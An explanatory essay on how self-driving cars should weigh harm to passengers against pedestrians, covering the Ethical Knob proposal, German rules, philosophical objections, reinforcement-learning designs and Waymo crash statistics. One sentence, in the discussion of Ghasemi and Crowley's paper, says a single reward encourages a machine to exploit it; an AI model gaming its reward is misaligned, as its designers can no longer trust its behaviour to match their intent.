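*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger decide, using a knob with three settings. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save others. In egoistic mode, it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. If the passenger's life is not at stake, as when the car has to hit either several pedestrians or one bystander, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

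Much of the case for the knob is legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity for people who harm others to escape a serious danger they did not cause. A human driver who stays on course to save his own life may avoid punishment, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence covers him, and Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would excuse programming a car to kill many people to save one. With a knob, the passenger makes the choice to protect his own life, so they argue that the defence may apply. The passenger could still have to pay compensation, and an insurer could charge more for a selfish setting.

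Contissa and colleagues list a present danger among the requirements for the defence, which weakens the argument because a passenger who turns the knob in his driveway is not yet in danger.

Because real cars work with probabilities, the proposal also includes a knob with continuous settings, which gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of dying and picks the manoeuvre with the lower result. In the table, swerving endangers only the passenger and going straight endangers only the third party.

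| Passenger's weight | Passenger's chance of death if the car swerves | Third party's chance of death if it goes straight | Weighted risks | The car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Straight |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 and 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.020 and 0.01 | Straight |

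In the last case, the car kills somebody for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and argue that a manufacturer whose knob allows an illegal setting should share the liability. At a setting of x, the car endangers the third party whenever that person's chance of death is less than x/(1 − x) times the passenger's. This ratio is 1.5 at a setting of 0.6, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. A legislature could cap the ratio at 2, for example, which would limit the knob to about 0.67.

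The continuous knob is a weighted sum, so in the truck example no setting would make the car swerve halfway.

The number of passengers matters too. Contissa and colleagues take the first row of the table and put four people in the car and two in its path. The totals become 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car now goes straight. That choice is reasonable only if the car counts the people outside it as accurately as its own passengers.

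The more basic objection to letting passengers choose the weights is that pedestrians have no say in the choice. Bracanović argues in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means, because nobody can presume their consent. Someone who orders a pizza can assume that the delivery driver agrees to bring it, but not that he agrees to be run over to stop the customer's car from hitting a truck.

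Pedestrians would also have to guess how an approaching car's weights were set. Yoo and Slavkovik model such encounters as a game between pedestrians and two types of car, one that prioritizes the people inside it and one that prioritizes the people outside.

### One setting for everybody

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would make everyone worse off, including the people who chose them. In *Autonomous cars*, a presentation of their paper, Pan (2022) gives an example with three people in two cars. An average of 1.5 people die if the settings are selfish, and one person dies if a mandatory setting minimises casualties.

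One way to get these figures is to assume that two people share a car and the third rides alone, that everybody is equally likely to be in any seat, and that the people in one of the cars must die. Chance determines which car gets to decide. A selfish car always sacrifices the other one, so one or two people die, with equal probability. A car that minimises casualties always sacrifices the person riding alone. On these assumptions, your own chance of dying would be:

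| | Others minimise casualties | Others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| You minimise casualties | 33% | 67% |
| You are selfish | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others do, you are safer with a selfish setting. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of dying instead of 33 per cent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bracanović reports that Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the state can get people out of it, by requiring manufacturers to use a setting that minimises harm to everybody affected.

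The argument assumes that anyone could end up as either a passenger or a pedestrian. But a person who always rides alone and often meets groups of pedestrians might be safer if all cars put their passengers first, and someone who never rides in a car can only gain from the mandate. Traffic therefore resembles a prisoner's dilemma for people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, and is closer to a conflict of interest for everyone else.

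Minimising total harm also gives no answer when two options have equal totals, as swerving and staying in the lane do in the truck example. A state that mandated this rule would need a second rule to choose between the pedestrian and the passenger. A mandatory setting could take another form, such as a limit on any one person's risk, but the example with three people gives no reason to prefer that to minimising total harm.

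Bracanović rejects mandatory settings as well. He argues that they take a life-and-death moral choice away from the individual, and that the state would be using the people it sacrifices merely as a means. He thinks a vote would not help, since a majority can be wrong. He compares such rules to a hospital that kills one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones. Once people knew about such a rule, he argues, fear and distrust could do more harm than the rule prevented. The comparison seems strained because the healthy patient would otherwise be safe, while everybody on the road already faces some risk from cars, and a good setting would lower that risk for most of them.

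His own proposal is to build cars with no rule for choosing one life over another. But a car trained on rewards will have such a rule in practice, because whatever it learns will favour someone. If the designers of the car in the truck example specify no preference and it holds its lane by default, the pedestrian still faces a risk of 9.

Letting manufacturers set the weights has the least support. Contissa and colleagues expect the market to push manufacturers towards protecting passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent. The Chinese study that Takaguchi and colleagues cite supports this, since its 580 participants would pay more for a car that saved its occupants. A manufacturer that protected pedestrians better than its competitors would risk losing customers, unless the law held the others to the same standard.

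### Comfort, speed and other people's risk

Few people would object to a passenger choosing how gently the car accelerates on an empty road, and personal settings of this kind already exist in research systems such as Pathare's truck policy. But in a weighted sum, raising the weight on a passenger's comfort lowers the relative weight on every other objective, including avoiding harm to pedestrians.

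Suppose a car gives pedestrian risk a weight of 0.5, passenger risk 0.3 and delay 0.2. A passenger in a hurry doubles the weight on delay to 0.4, and the software rescales all three weights to add up to 1. The weight on pedestrian risk falls to 0.42 and the weight on delay becomes 0.33. Pedestrian risk now counts 1.25 times as much as delay, down from 2.5 times, although the passenger changed only the weight on delay. The ratio would fall to 1.25 even without the rescaling.

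Comfort can have the same effect. A passenger who dislikes hard braking may think this preference affects only him, but a car that avoids hard braking has to start braking earlier, which is good for pedestrians, or stop later, which is dangerous. The risk that speed poses to others depends on the place. Going faster on an empty motorway mostly endangers the passenger who asked for it, but going faster beside a row of parked cars also endangers pedestrians.

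It is therefore more useful to limit passengers' choices by their effect on other people's risk than by the name of the setting. A designer could cap the risk to anyone outside the car and let the passenger choose freely among the policies that stay within the cap. A cap for each encounter would automatically leave more freedom on an empty road than outside a school. But passengers in a hurry would use all the risk the cap allowed, so it has to be set at a level pedestrians could accept from every car, not just an occasional one.

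Passengers who want to be more altruistic cause fewer problems, but they can't always take on the extra risk alone. Swerving towards a truck to avoid a pedestrian also puts the truck driver at some risk. A parent who accepts more danger for the sake of pedestrians may have a child in the back seat who did not agree to it.

### What German rules fix

Germany passed the first comprehensive national law on autonomous driving in July 2021. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, had already considered many of the same questions and drawn up twenty rules. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of Germany's largest motoring club. None was listed as representing pedestrians or cyclists. The rules are advisory, but Traffic Technology Today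 reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them.

A designer could use some of them directly:

| Rule | What it gives a reward designer |
|---|---|
| Automated driving must cause less harm than human driving | A limit on total harm |
| People come before animals and property | A priority ordering |
| No distinctions by age, sex or physical and mental condition | A ban on certain weights |
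| Programming may reduce the number of injuries if everybody's risk falls equally | A limit on how the gains are shared |
| People who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people | Perhaps a priority ordering, once someone defines "uninvolved" |
| No offsetting of victims against one another | No number or formula |

Putting people before property rules out some published rewards. Li and Okhrin's collision penalties, for example, could on their own make a car endanger a pedestrian to spare an empty parked car. The commission admitted that a strict ordering can go wrong, such as when hitting a road tanker causes an oil spill. It kept the rule anyway, because a simple rule that works in most cases seemed better than one no car could yet apply.

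The commission compared its rule on equal reductions to vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it harms a few people. Suppose human drivers expose pedestrians to a risk of 12 and passengers to a risk of 3. One self-driving car halves both, to 6 and 1.5, for a total of 7.5. Another brings both to 3, for a total of 6. The second car has the lower total, but it breaks the rule because its passengers' risk doesn't fall. The first car satisfies the rule if "in equal measure" refers to proportions. If the phrase refers to amounts, the first car breaks the rule too, because it lowers the pedestrians' risk by 6 and the passengers' by only 1.5.

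The commission did not fully settle how to weigh harm to a passenger against harm to a pedestrian. Takaguchi and colleagues read the rule about uninvolved people as a ban on sacrificing pedestrians to save occupants. If that ban were a strict priority, the car in the truck example would swerve, giving the passenger a risk of 9. But the commission also held that nobody may oblige a car's user to sacrifice his life for others, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. A pedestrian who steps into the road may not count as uninvolved, either. A designer could therefore find support in the commission's rules for either swerving or holding the lane.

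The commission was wary of letting either a programmer or the state decide. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. A human driver can decide whether to risk his own life. The commission considered a programmer's choice, even a correct one, to be someone else's decision about the driver's death, and it feared paternalism if the state prescribed the answer. Although a car trained on rewards will take some action in such a dilemma, the commission concluded that nobody can program the choice in a way that is beyond ethical question.

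The 2021 law turned part of this advice into binding requirements, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) translates the relevant passages. (Lütge was also a member of the commission.) A car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of the different legal interests, with human life first. If the car must endanger one human life or another, the system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The German text uses the word *Gewichtung*, or weighting.

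The statute sets a priority ordering and bans some weights, but gives no numbers. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that it does not define personal characteristics, and they question whether obeying traffic rules counts as one. If it does, the responsibility discount in Geisslinger's planner could be illegal in unavoidable accidents. They also want a clear statement on whether the number of people at risk may count, and argue that the public sector, not companies, should settle this. Kirchmair (2023) refers to the statute's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

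The statute apparently also leaves open the balance between passengers and pedestrians, since being inside or outside the car is not much like a personal characteristic such as age or sex. A manufacturer could give harm to passengers twice the weight of harm to pedestrians without using any such characteristic, though the commission's advice would count against it.

International guidance from the same period was no more specific. Kriebitz and colleagues quote a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe principle that an automated vehicle must not cause "any non-tolerable risk". The principle sets a limit, but a designer would still have to find out what level of risk is tolerable and to whom.

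The German law mainly covers vehicles that companies and public bodies operate in approved areas, supervised by a person who can switch the driving system off. The operator of such a vehicle, as well as the manufacturer, might therefore set the weights. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't buy the car, so the surveys about buying are less relevant to them. In early 2026, the industry association Bitkom called for an operating permit valid across the EU, simpler extensions of approved areas, and permission for companies as well as individuals to act as supervisors (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, 2026).

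### Access to the weights

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority can request data from autonomous cars, particularly for research into accidents. Kriebitz and colleagues list positions, times of use, alternative manoeuvres, environmental conditions, speed and communications, but not reward weights. The commission had come closer to calling for disclosure by recommending that guidance for programming the cars be as transparent as possible and that an independent body review it.

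Access to the weights alone would not be enough for a regulator, because their effect also depends on the units of each term and on the car's predictions. The regulator would need the complete reward function, the harm formula, the limits, and evidence of how accurately the car predicts what pedestrians will do.

Records of the car's decisions could reveal some of this even if the manufacturer kept the reward function secret. Suppose a car could have swerved, with a risk of 1 for the pedestrian and 3 for its passenger, but it held its lane, with a risk of 4 for the pedestrian and 1 for the passenger. If it was minimising a weighted sum of these risks, with weights adding up to 1, the pedestrian's weight was at most 0.4, so the passenger counted at least one and a half times as much. A few hundred such records would narrow the range considerably. The car would have to store its risk estimates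 for the manoeuvres it rejected, and a law could require that without prescribing any weights.

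## Is weighing one person's harm against another's the right approach?

An auditor with enough driving records could work out how a car trades a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's. Some critics think the car should not make that trade. Others accept the trade but think designers base the weights on poor evidence or set them wrong. Changing the weights could satisfy these critics, but not those who reject the trade itself.

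### Crash dilemmas as evidence

Trolley-style dilemmas have shaped much of the debate about weights. In 2016, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued against relying on them, roughly as follows:

1. In a trolley case, the outcome of each choice is certain, and nobody asks who is responsible for the danger.
2. A car in traffic has only probabilities, and questions of responsibility are unavoidable.
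3. Reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.
4. Trolley cases are therefore a poor guide to how cars should handle crashes.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, uses real crashes to illustrate the point about responsibility. When an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, people immediately asked who was responsible. But when students ask whether someone who pushed a man off a bridge to stop a trolley would go to jail, philosophy teachers usually tell them to ignore the question.

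Other critics doubt that cars will face such choices. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, argues that a car slow enough to choose between victims is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while a faster one would probably lack the control to carry out its choice. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) uses the dynamics of braking and tyre grip to argue that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

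In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, Julian De Freitas and three colleagues call dilemmas about whom a car should harm too contrived to inform engineering or policy. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) suggest testing cars for common sense instead. They argue that society presumes people who pass a driving test have enough common sense to behave ethically in new situations, but a car should have to demonstrate it. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that people who use dilemmas to validate decision algorithms misunderstand what the dilemmas are for.

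In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies that a case can be informative even if it never happens. The ideal gas law assumes particles that take up no space, which no real gas has, but it still describes the behavior of many real gases. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into him, it will kill him but save them. A rule that considered only total harm would require the car to kill him. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, which suggests that doing harm differs morally from allowing it. A reward based only on injuries does not capture this difference.

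Keeling also responds to the premise about risk. Choosing under uncertainty requires estimates of how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Trolley cases help only with judging how bad an outcome is, but expected harm can't be calculated without that judgment. He concedes that trolley cases are unsuitable as direct instructions for a car, because they assume information the car will not have.

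These criticisms count against particular ways of finding weights, such as copying them from the Moral Machine, but they don't show that weighing is wrong. Davnall's rule would avoid weights in emergencies if swerving were always worse for everybody. But in the truck example, holding the lane is worst for the pedestrian, so anyone who called it the least risky choice would already be weighing her risk against the passenger's.

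Himmelreich also objects that answering a dilemma gives one person's moral view, when society needs a compromise among many. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the rules, but points out that people could agree on an immoral rule. Himmelreich thinks the hard questions come from mundane situations, such as crosswalks, where the car still has to balance people's interests.

### Driving as risk management

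In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the engineer Noah Goodall proposes treating the ethics of driving as risk management. He argues that driving decisions have uncertain outcomes, and that cars can use the method other fields already use for uncertain harms. This method multiplies each harm by its probability, like the risk scores in the truck example, and compares the totals.

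He takes an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the next lane would give it a better view but might cause a crash. The patent lists penalties, including these:

| Event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Getting hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
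| Getting hit by a large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing information from a camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |

Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples, but they are still weights. Hitting a pedestrian counts as much as five collisions with oncoming vehicles, and a one in 100,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts as much as a one in ten chance of losing the camera's information. Risk management replaces certain outcomes with probabilities, but someone still has to choose the magnitudes.

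The same issue arises with official values for life and time. Goodall quotes US government values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a person's travel time. Driving past the row of parked cars at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves a lone passenger ten seconds, worth about 4 cents. By those values, the higher speed is justified only if it adds less than about a one in 250 million chance of killing somebody.

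Minimising total risk can also shift danger from one person to another. Goodall describes a car driving between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Moving towards the small car lowers the total risk because a crash with it would be less severe. But over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone having asked the small-car drivers for their consent.

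He also warns against applying the value of a statistical life when death is fairly certain. People don't use it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and paying $9.4 million doesn't entitle anyone to kill. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply with the probability of death. A simple version would square each person's risk before adding them up. In the truck example, swerving and holding the lane would then each score 1 + 81 = 82. Swerving halfway would score 36 + 36 = 72, and the car would choose it because the score is lower. The car would still be weighing people's risks, but it would treat a risk to one person as worse than the same total risk split between two.

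Goodall also recommends risk management because, unlike opaque machine learning, it would let investigators trace a car's calculations after a crash and adjust the settings. That advantage may not carry over to reinforcement learning. A car trained with risk penalties may not calculate those penalties while driving, so an investigator could read them and still not know why the car braked late.

### Adding harms to different people

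A more basic objection is to adding different people's harms together at all. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He argued that a loss is bad for the person who suffers it, and that nobody suffers the combined loss of five people. He concluded that the total gives no reason to save the five, and said he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

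If Taurek is right, his argument counts against every rule that adds up harm, whatever its weights. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon offered a reply. Suppose a car must endanger either one person on the left or one on the right, and a coin toss is a fair way to choose. A second person then appears on the left. If a coin toss still decides, she can object that her life made no difference to the choice. This reply supports protecting the larger group when each person faces the same harm, without assuming that anyone experiences the combined harm.

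Scanlon's own theory, a form of contractualism, also restricts adding up harms. A rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, and people may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh one large one. In the calculation for the parked cars, by contrast, the ten-second savings would together be worth about as much as one life if cars passed such rows 250 million times. A contractualist would instead compare the strongest individual complaints, which are a passenger's loss of at most ten seconds on a trip at the lower speed and somebody's possible death at the higher speed.

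The result depends on whether we judge people's complaints by the risks they faced beforehand or by the outcomes. If we judge by outcomes, the higher speed seems wrong, because the person it kills has a far stronger complaint than any passenger whom a lower speed would delay. But almost any speed will eventually kill someone, so this approach could rule out ordinary driving. If we judge by risks beforehand, each pedestrian faces only a tiny extra risk, which she might accept in return for faster journeys of her own. The philosopher Johann Frick defended a version of this approach in 2015, but it has the problem that everybody could accept a rule that is practically certain to kill one of them.

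"Beforehand" can also mean different moments. Suppose people walk as often as they ride, and the truck example is typical of the dangers they face. Before they set out, each person faces an average risk of 5 if cars always hold the lane and 6 if cars always swerve halfway, so they would prefer cars to hold the lane. Once a pedestrian has stepped out, she faces a risk of 9 if the car holds the lane, while nobody faces a risk above 6 if it swerves halfway.

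Contractualism therefore counts against adding up harms but not against comparing them. The car still needs a scale on which a broken leg is worse than a delay but not as bad as death. Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, take a middle position and add up harms only if each is large enough relative to the harm on the other side. For a car, this could mean adding up injuries to several people but never letting seconds of delay outweigh a serious injury. A designer could approximate this by limiting injury risk before the car considers delay, but would still have to decide how small a risk is acceptable.

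### Who chose the journey

The objections so far have treated passengers and pedestrians as interchangeable. The case for giving more weight to harm to pedestrians is that passengers chose the journey and benefit from it, that pedestrians bear much of the danger without agreeing to it, and that people who endanger others for their own benefit should bear more of the danger themselves.

Supporters of equal treatment reply that a life counts the same inside a car as outside it. The two groups are also less distinct than the argument implies, because pedestrians benefit from buses, deliveries and ambulances, and a child in the back seat did not choose the journey.

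A good harm formula already gives a pedestrian a higher score because she has no vehicle body around her. A designer who also gives her harm a higher weight for that reason counts the same fact twice, which weakens lack of protection as a reason for the higher weight. Choice and benefit don't have this problem, because no injury curve includes them.

Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Kamm both think that people who cause a danger may be liable to bear more of it. A speeding passenger who took over the controls would then have a weaker claim to protection, and so would a pedestrian who ran out recklessly. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White instead draw on the early trolley literature to separate people involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not. This distinction clearly protects someone waiting at a bus stop, but it is less clear whether it protects a pedestrian crossing the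 road.

Keeling mentions that a manufacturer might also have a special obligation to protect its passengers, as a taxi driver plausibly does. But a duty to help one person doesn't usually permit harming another. Keeling recounts the philosopher Philippa Foot's explanation that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs because the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to aid. By that reasoning, a manufacturer owes its passengers good seat belts and airbags, but may not protect them by steering danger towards pedestrians. The distinction is harder to apply in the truck example because the car does harm either way. If it holds its lane, it hits the pedestrian, and if it swerves, it drives its own passenger towards a truck.

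People may accept some difference in treatment when the choice involves risks instead of certain deaths. Sebastian Krügel, a researcher in Ingolstadt, reports a study in which participants were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users. This suggests that the conflict between the car people approve of and the car they would buy may be milder in ordinary traffic. But a designer can't determine from this finding how much extra risk a passenger should take for a pedestrian's sake.

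All of these arguments concern particular weights, and most of them support giving one person's harm more weight without showing how much more. In the truck example, if a weighted sum favours the pedestrian even slightly, the car swerves fully. A designer who thinks the passenger should bear only slightly more risk could instead set separate limits of 6 for the pedestrian and 7 for the passenger. Swerving halfway is the only manoeuvre that stays within both limits.

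### Reasons instead of rewards

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, objects to expressing morality as reward at all. Its argument has three steps:

1. A moral reward assigns numbers to the outcomes of actions.
2. Some moral theories judge actions by something else, such as duties, and philosophers dispute whether every theory can be restated in terms of outcomes.
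3. A designer who relies on moral rewards therefore commits the machine to one family of theories, and hides its answer to moral conflicts in the arithmetic.

The best reply to the objection that weighing harms leaves out duties is to define outcomes broadly. In Keeling's model of choice under risk, an outcome can include how it came about, so a death the car caused can score worse than one it allowed. This approach can account for many duties, but perhaps not all. A reward that covered these duties would also need more information than a list of injuries.

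The thesis proposes replacing moral rewards with reasons. Its agent first identifies morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person in the water". Default rules connect each fact to an obligation, and when rules conflict, the one ranked higher overrides the other. To make the agent comply, one module blocks forbidden actions, such as pushing someone off a bridge, and a separate network is trained to carry out rescues. The agent still learns its everyday task from ordinary rewards.

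The agent learns its reasons case by case. If it passes a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent then adds a rule for that reason, or reorders its reasons if it had ranked two wrongly. In the prototype, a rule-based program acted as the judge. Because the same relevant facts always lead to the same obligations, an inspector can check the reasoning directly instead of inferring it from weights.

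The method would have to handle uncertainty if it were applied to driving. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90 per cent chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk and a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road. Multiplying these gives a 63 per cent chance that she ends up in front of the car. A default rule applies only if "a pedestrian is in danger" counts as true, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. The rule would apply here with a cut-off of 50 per cent but not with one of 70 per cent. The cut-off partly serves the purpose of a weight, because a lower one gives pedestrians more protection and passengers more delay.

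The thesis acknowledges that intuitions about its bridge case depend on how likely and how severe each harm is. It discusses as a problem that its framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and considers ranking reasons by their expected outcomes in future work. Such a ranking would again require estimates of probability and harm, though the designer could still have some prohibitions apply regardless of the calculation.

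*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 critique by Majid Ghasemi and Mark Crowley, argues that rules struggle with ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides trade-offs and encourages the machine to exploit it. The paper proposes training stable dispositions, the machine equivalent of virtues, which should persist when incentives change. The machine would learn partly from imperfect examples of good behaviour. In the full design, a guard first blocks actions that break firm safety constraints, and a router then chooses between a policy trained for virtue and one trained for good outcomes.

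One component uses a "virtue prior", a template that says how often a virtuous agent would take each action. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × L

where L is the average squared difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and the template's. Suppose the template slows down beside parked cars 90 per cent of the time, and keeping up speed earns 1 extra point. With λ = 1, the best policy slows down only 40 per cent of the time. With λ = 5, it does so 80 per cent of the time.

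Somebody has to choose λ, the weight on virtue. Ghasemi and Crowley call it a dial between competence at the task and moral conformity. They leave open whether any such design can avoid reducing ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that this reduction may be a limit of standard reinforcement learning. Their paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments of its own.

Their proposed test for agents would be useful even for a car trained on weighted harms. A tester would change the incentives and check whether the good behaviour lasts. In the example with λ = 5, a car retrained with double the reward for keeping up speed would slow down 70 per cent of the time instead of 80.

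## Has any of this been shown to work on real roads?

The designs described so far ran in simulators, on recorded traffic or in small games. Driverless taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on American roads. Their crash records show how often the cars hurt people, but not how the software weighs one person's safety against another's, so a good record isn't evidence for any particular set of weights.

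### What developers disclose

Apple's researchers described the reward terms of their self-play policy, but they drove it only in simulation. Companies with cars on the road publish different information. Waymo, for example, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports its crash rates on a public safety page and explains how it decides that new software is ready. It writes a safety case, which is a formal, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and checks each new version against acceptance criteria.

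That sounds more like a ceiling on risk than a weighted sum, but Waymo's page doesn't give the ceiling or specify whether pedestrians and passengers have separate ones. It also contains no reward terms or weights. The page is meant to report crashes, so the omission doesn't show whether Waymo trains its cars with such weights or has described them elsewhere.

Crashes have forced companies to disclose a little more. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise then had to describe part of its software to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), whether the car pulled over or stayed where it was after a collision depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it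 seemed. The aim was to minimise safety risks "and other disruption". The design therefore balanced danger against disruption in some way, but Cruise did not disclose how much weight each received or whether its engineers had written the rule by hand or trained it.

### Injury figures for a working fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The rates below are per million miles. The pedestrian and cyclist rates are Waymo's crash counts divided by its mileage.

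| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 0.026 | 0.34 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 0.033 | 0.24 | −86% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death of anyone | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the first row, there were 7 crashes, compared with the 93 Waymo would have expected. The table has no injury rate for passengers because federal crash reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of occupants hurt. The closest substitute is airbag deployment in the Waymo car, which doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside.

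Waymo produced these figures itself, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations. The human rates for injury crashes include a correction for the 32 per cent that drivers don't report to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89 per cent fewer. The figures compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show how it compares with a careful driver.

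Pedestrians and the car's own passengers both seem to do far better than they would with human drivers, with reductions in harm of 93 and 95 per cent. The similarity of these figures doesn't mean that the car weights the two groups equally, because better sensors and lower speeds protect both. A car that gave its passengers twice the weight of pedestrians could produce the same figures.

People in other vehicles benefit less. Subtracting the third row from the fourth gives the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed only in another vehicle. It is 0.24 for Waymo and 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of 56 per cent. The smaller benefit may reflect how airbags deploy in rear-end collisions, rather than a car that protects itself first. Of the 79 crashes in which any airbag deployed, 34 were rear-end collisions, where the front airbags are more likely to deploy in the vehicle behind.

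A review by journalists had similar findings. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution. One Waymo stopped in the right lane of a motorway, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV that tried to drive around it collided with a pickup truck, which ended up on the road below. The review is independent, but it relies on reports Waymo submits to NHTSA.

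### Injuries from braking

In six of those 48 crashes, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle when somebody hit it from behind. Braking for people outside a car can also hurt the people inside without a collision. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025. The figures come from federal workplace records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash, sprains and other injuries. One Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that its test driver needed 175 days off work.

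None of these injuries appears in the table, because Waymo's figures cover only trips without a human driver and the comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the car. The harm formula that Li and Okhrin took from Geisslinger's planner also covers only collisions, so it would score the test driver's injury as zero. A comfort term might penalise the hard braking, but it would measure an injury that keeps someone off work for a long time on the same scale as minor discomfort.

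Braking was presumably still the right choice if the children were in danger. But Zoox test drivers complained that the car braked hard for things it had wrongly detected, which protects nobody. A designer who wants to count braking injuries needs to know how often ordinary passengers suffer them, and neither the crash reports nor the workplace records cover that.

### The miles needed to test a weight

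The direct test would give half of a fleet one set of weights and the other half another, then compare the number of deaths. Suppose the first half kills 1.2 people per 100 million miles, close to the recent American average for all traffic, and the new weights would cut that by a fifth, to 0.96. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each half has to drive about

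miles = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two death rates, and 7.84 follows from the chosen chance of detection and significance level. With rates per 100 million miles, the formula gives 7.84 × 2.16 / 0.0576 = 294, or about 29 billion miles for each half.

The test would therefore take about 59 billion miles, more than 200 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. The Understanding AI journalists estimate that Waymo's cars drove over 100 million miles in the seven months they studied. At that pace, the test would last around three centuries, and about 635 people would die during it. A fleet with a fifth of the assumed death rate would need five times as many miles, because deaths would be rarer. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

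Counting injuries is quicker but would still take too long. To detect a cut of one fifth, the first half of the fleet needs about 353 crashes that injure a pedestrian, which would take nearly 14 billion miles at Waymo's current rate. Even a doubling of these crashes could go unnoticed. If a second fleet drove 271 million miles with different weights and had 14 such crashes to Waymo's 7, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 19 per cent of the time.

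A change of weights may also move danger from one group to another without changing the total. Total deaths would not show this shift, so researchers would have to compare pedestrian and passenger deaths separately, which would leave fewer deaths in each comparison.

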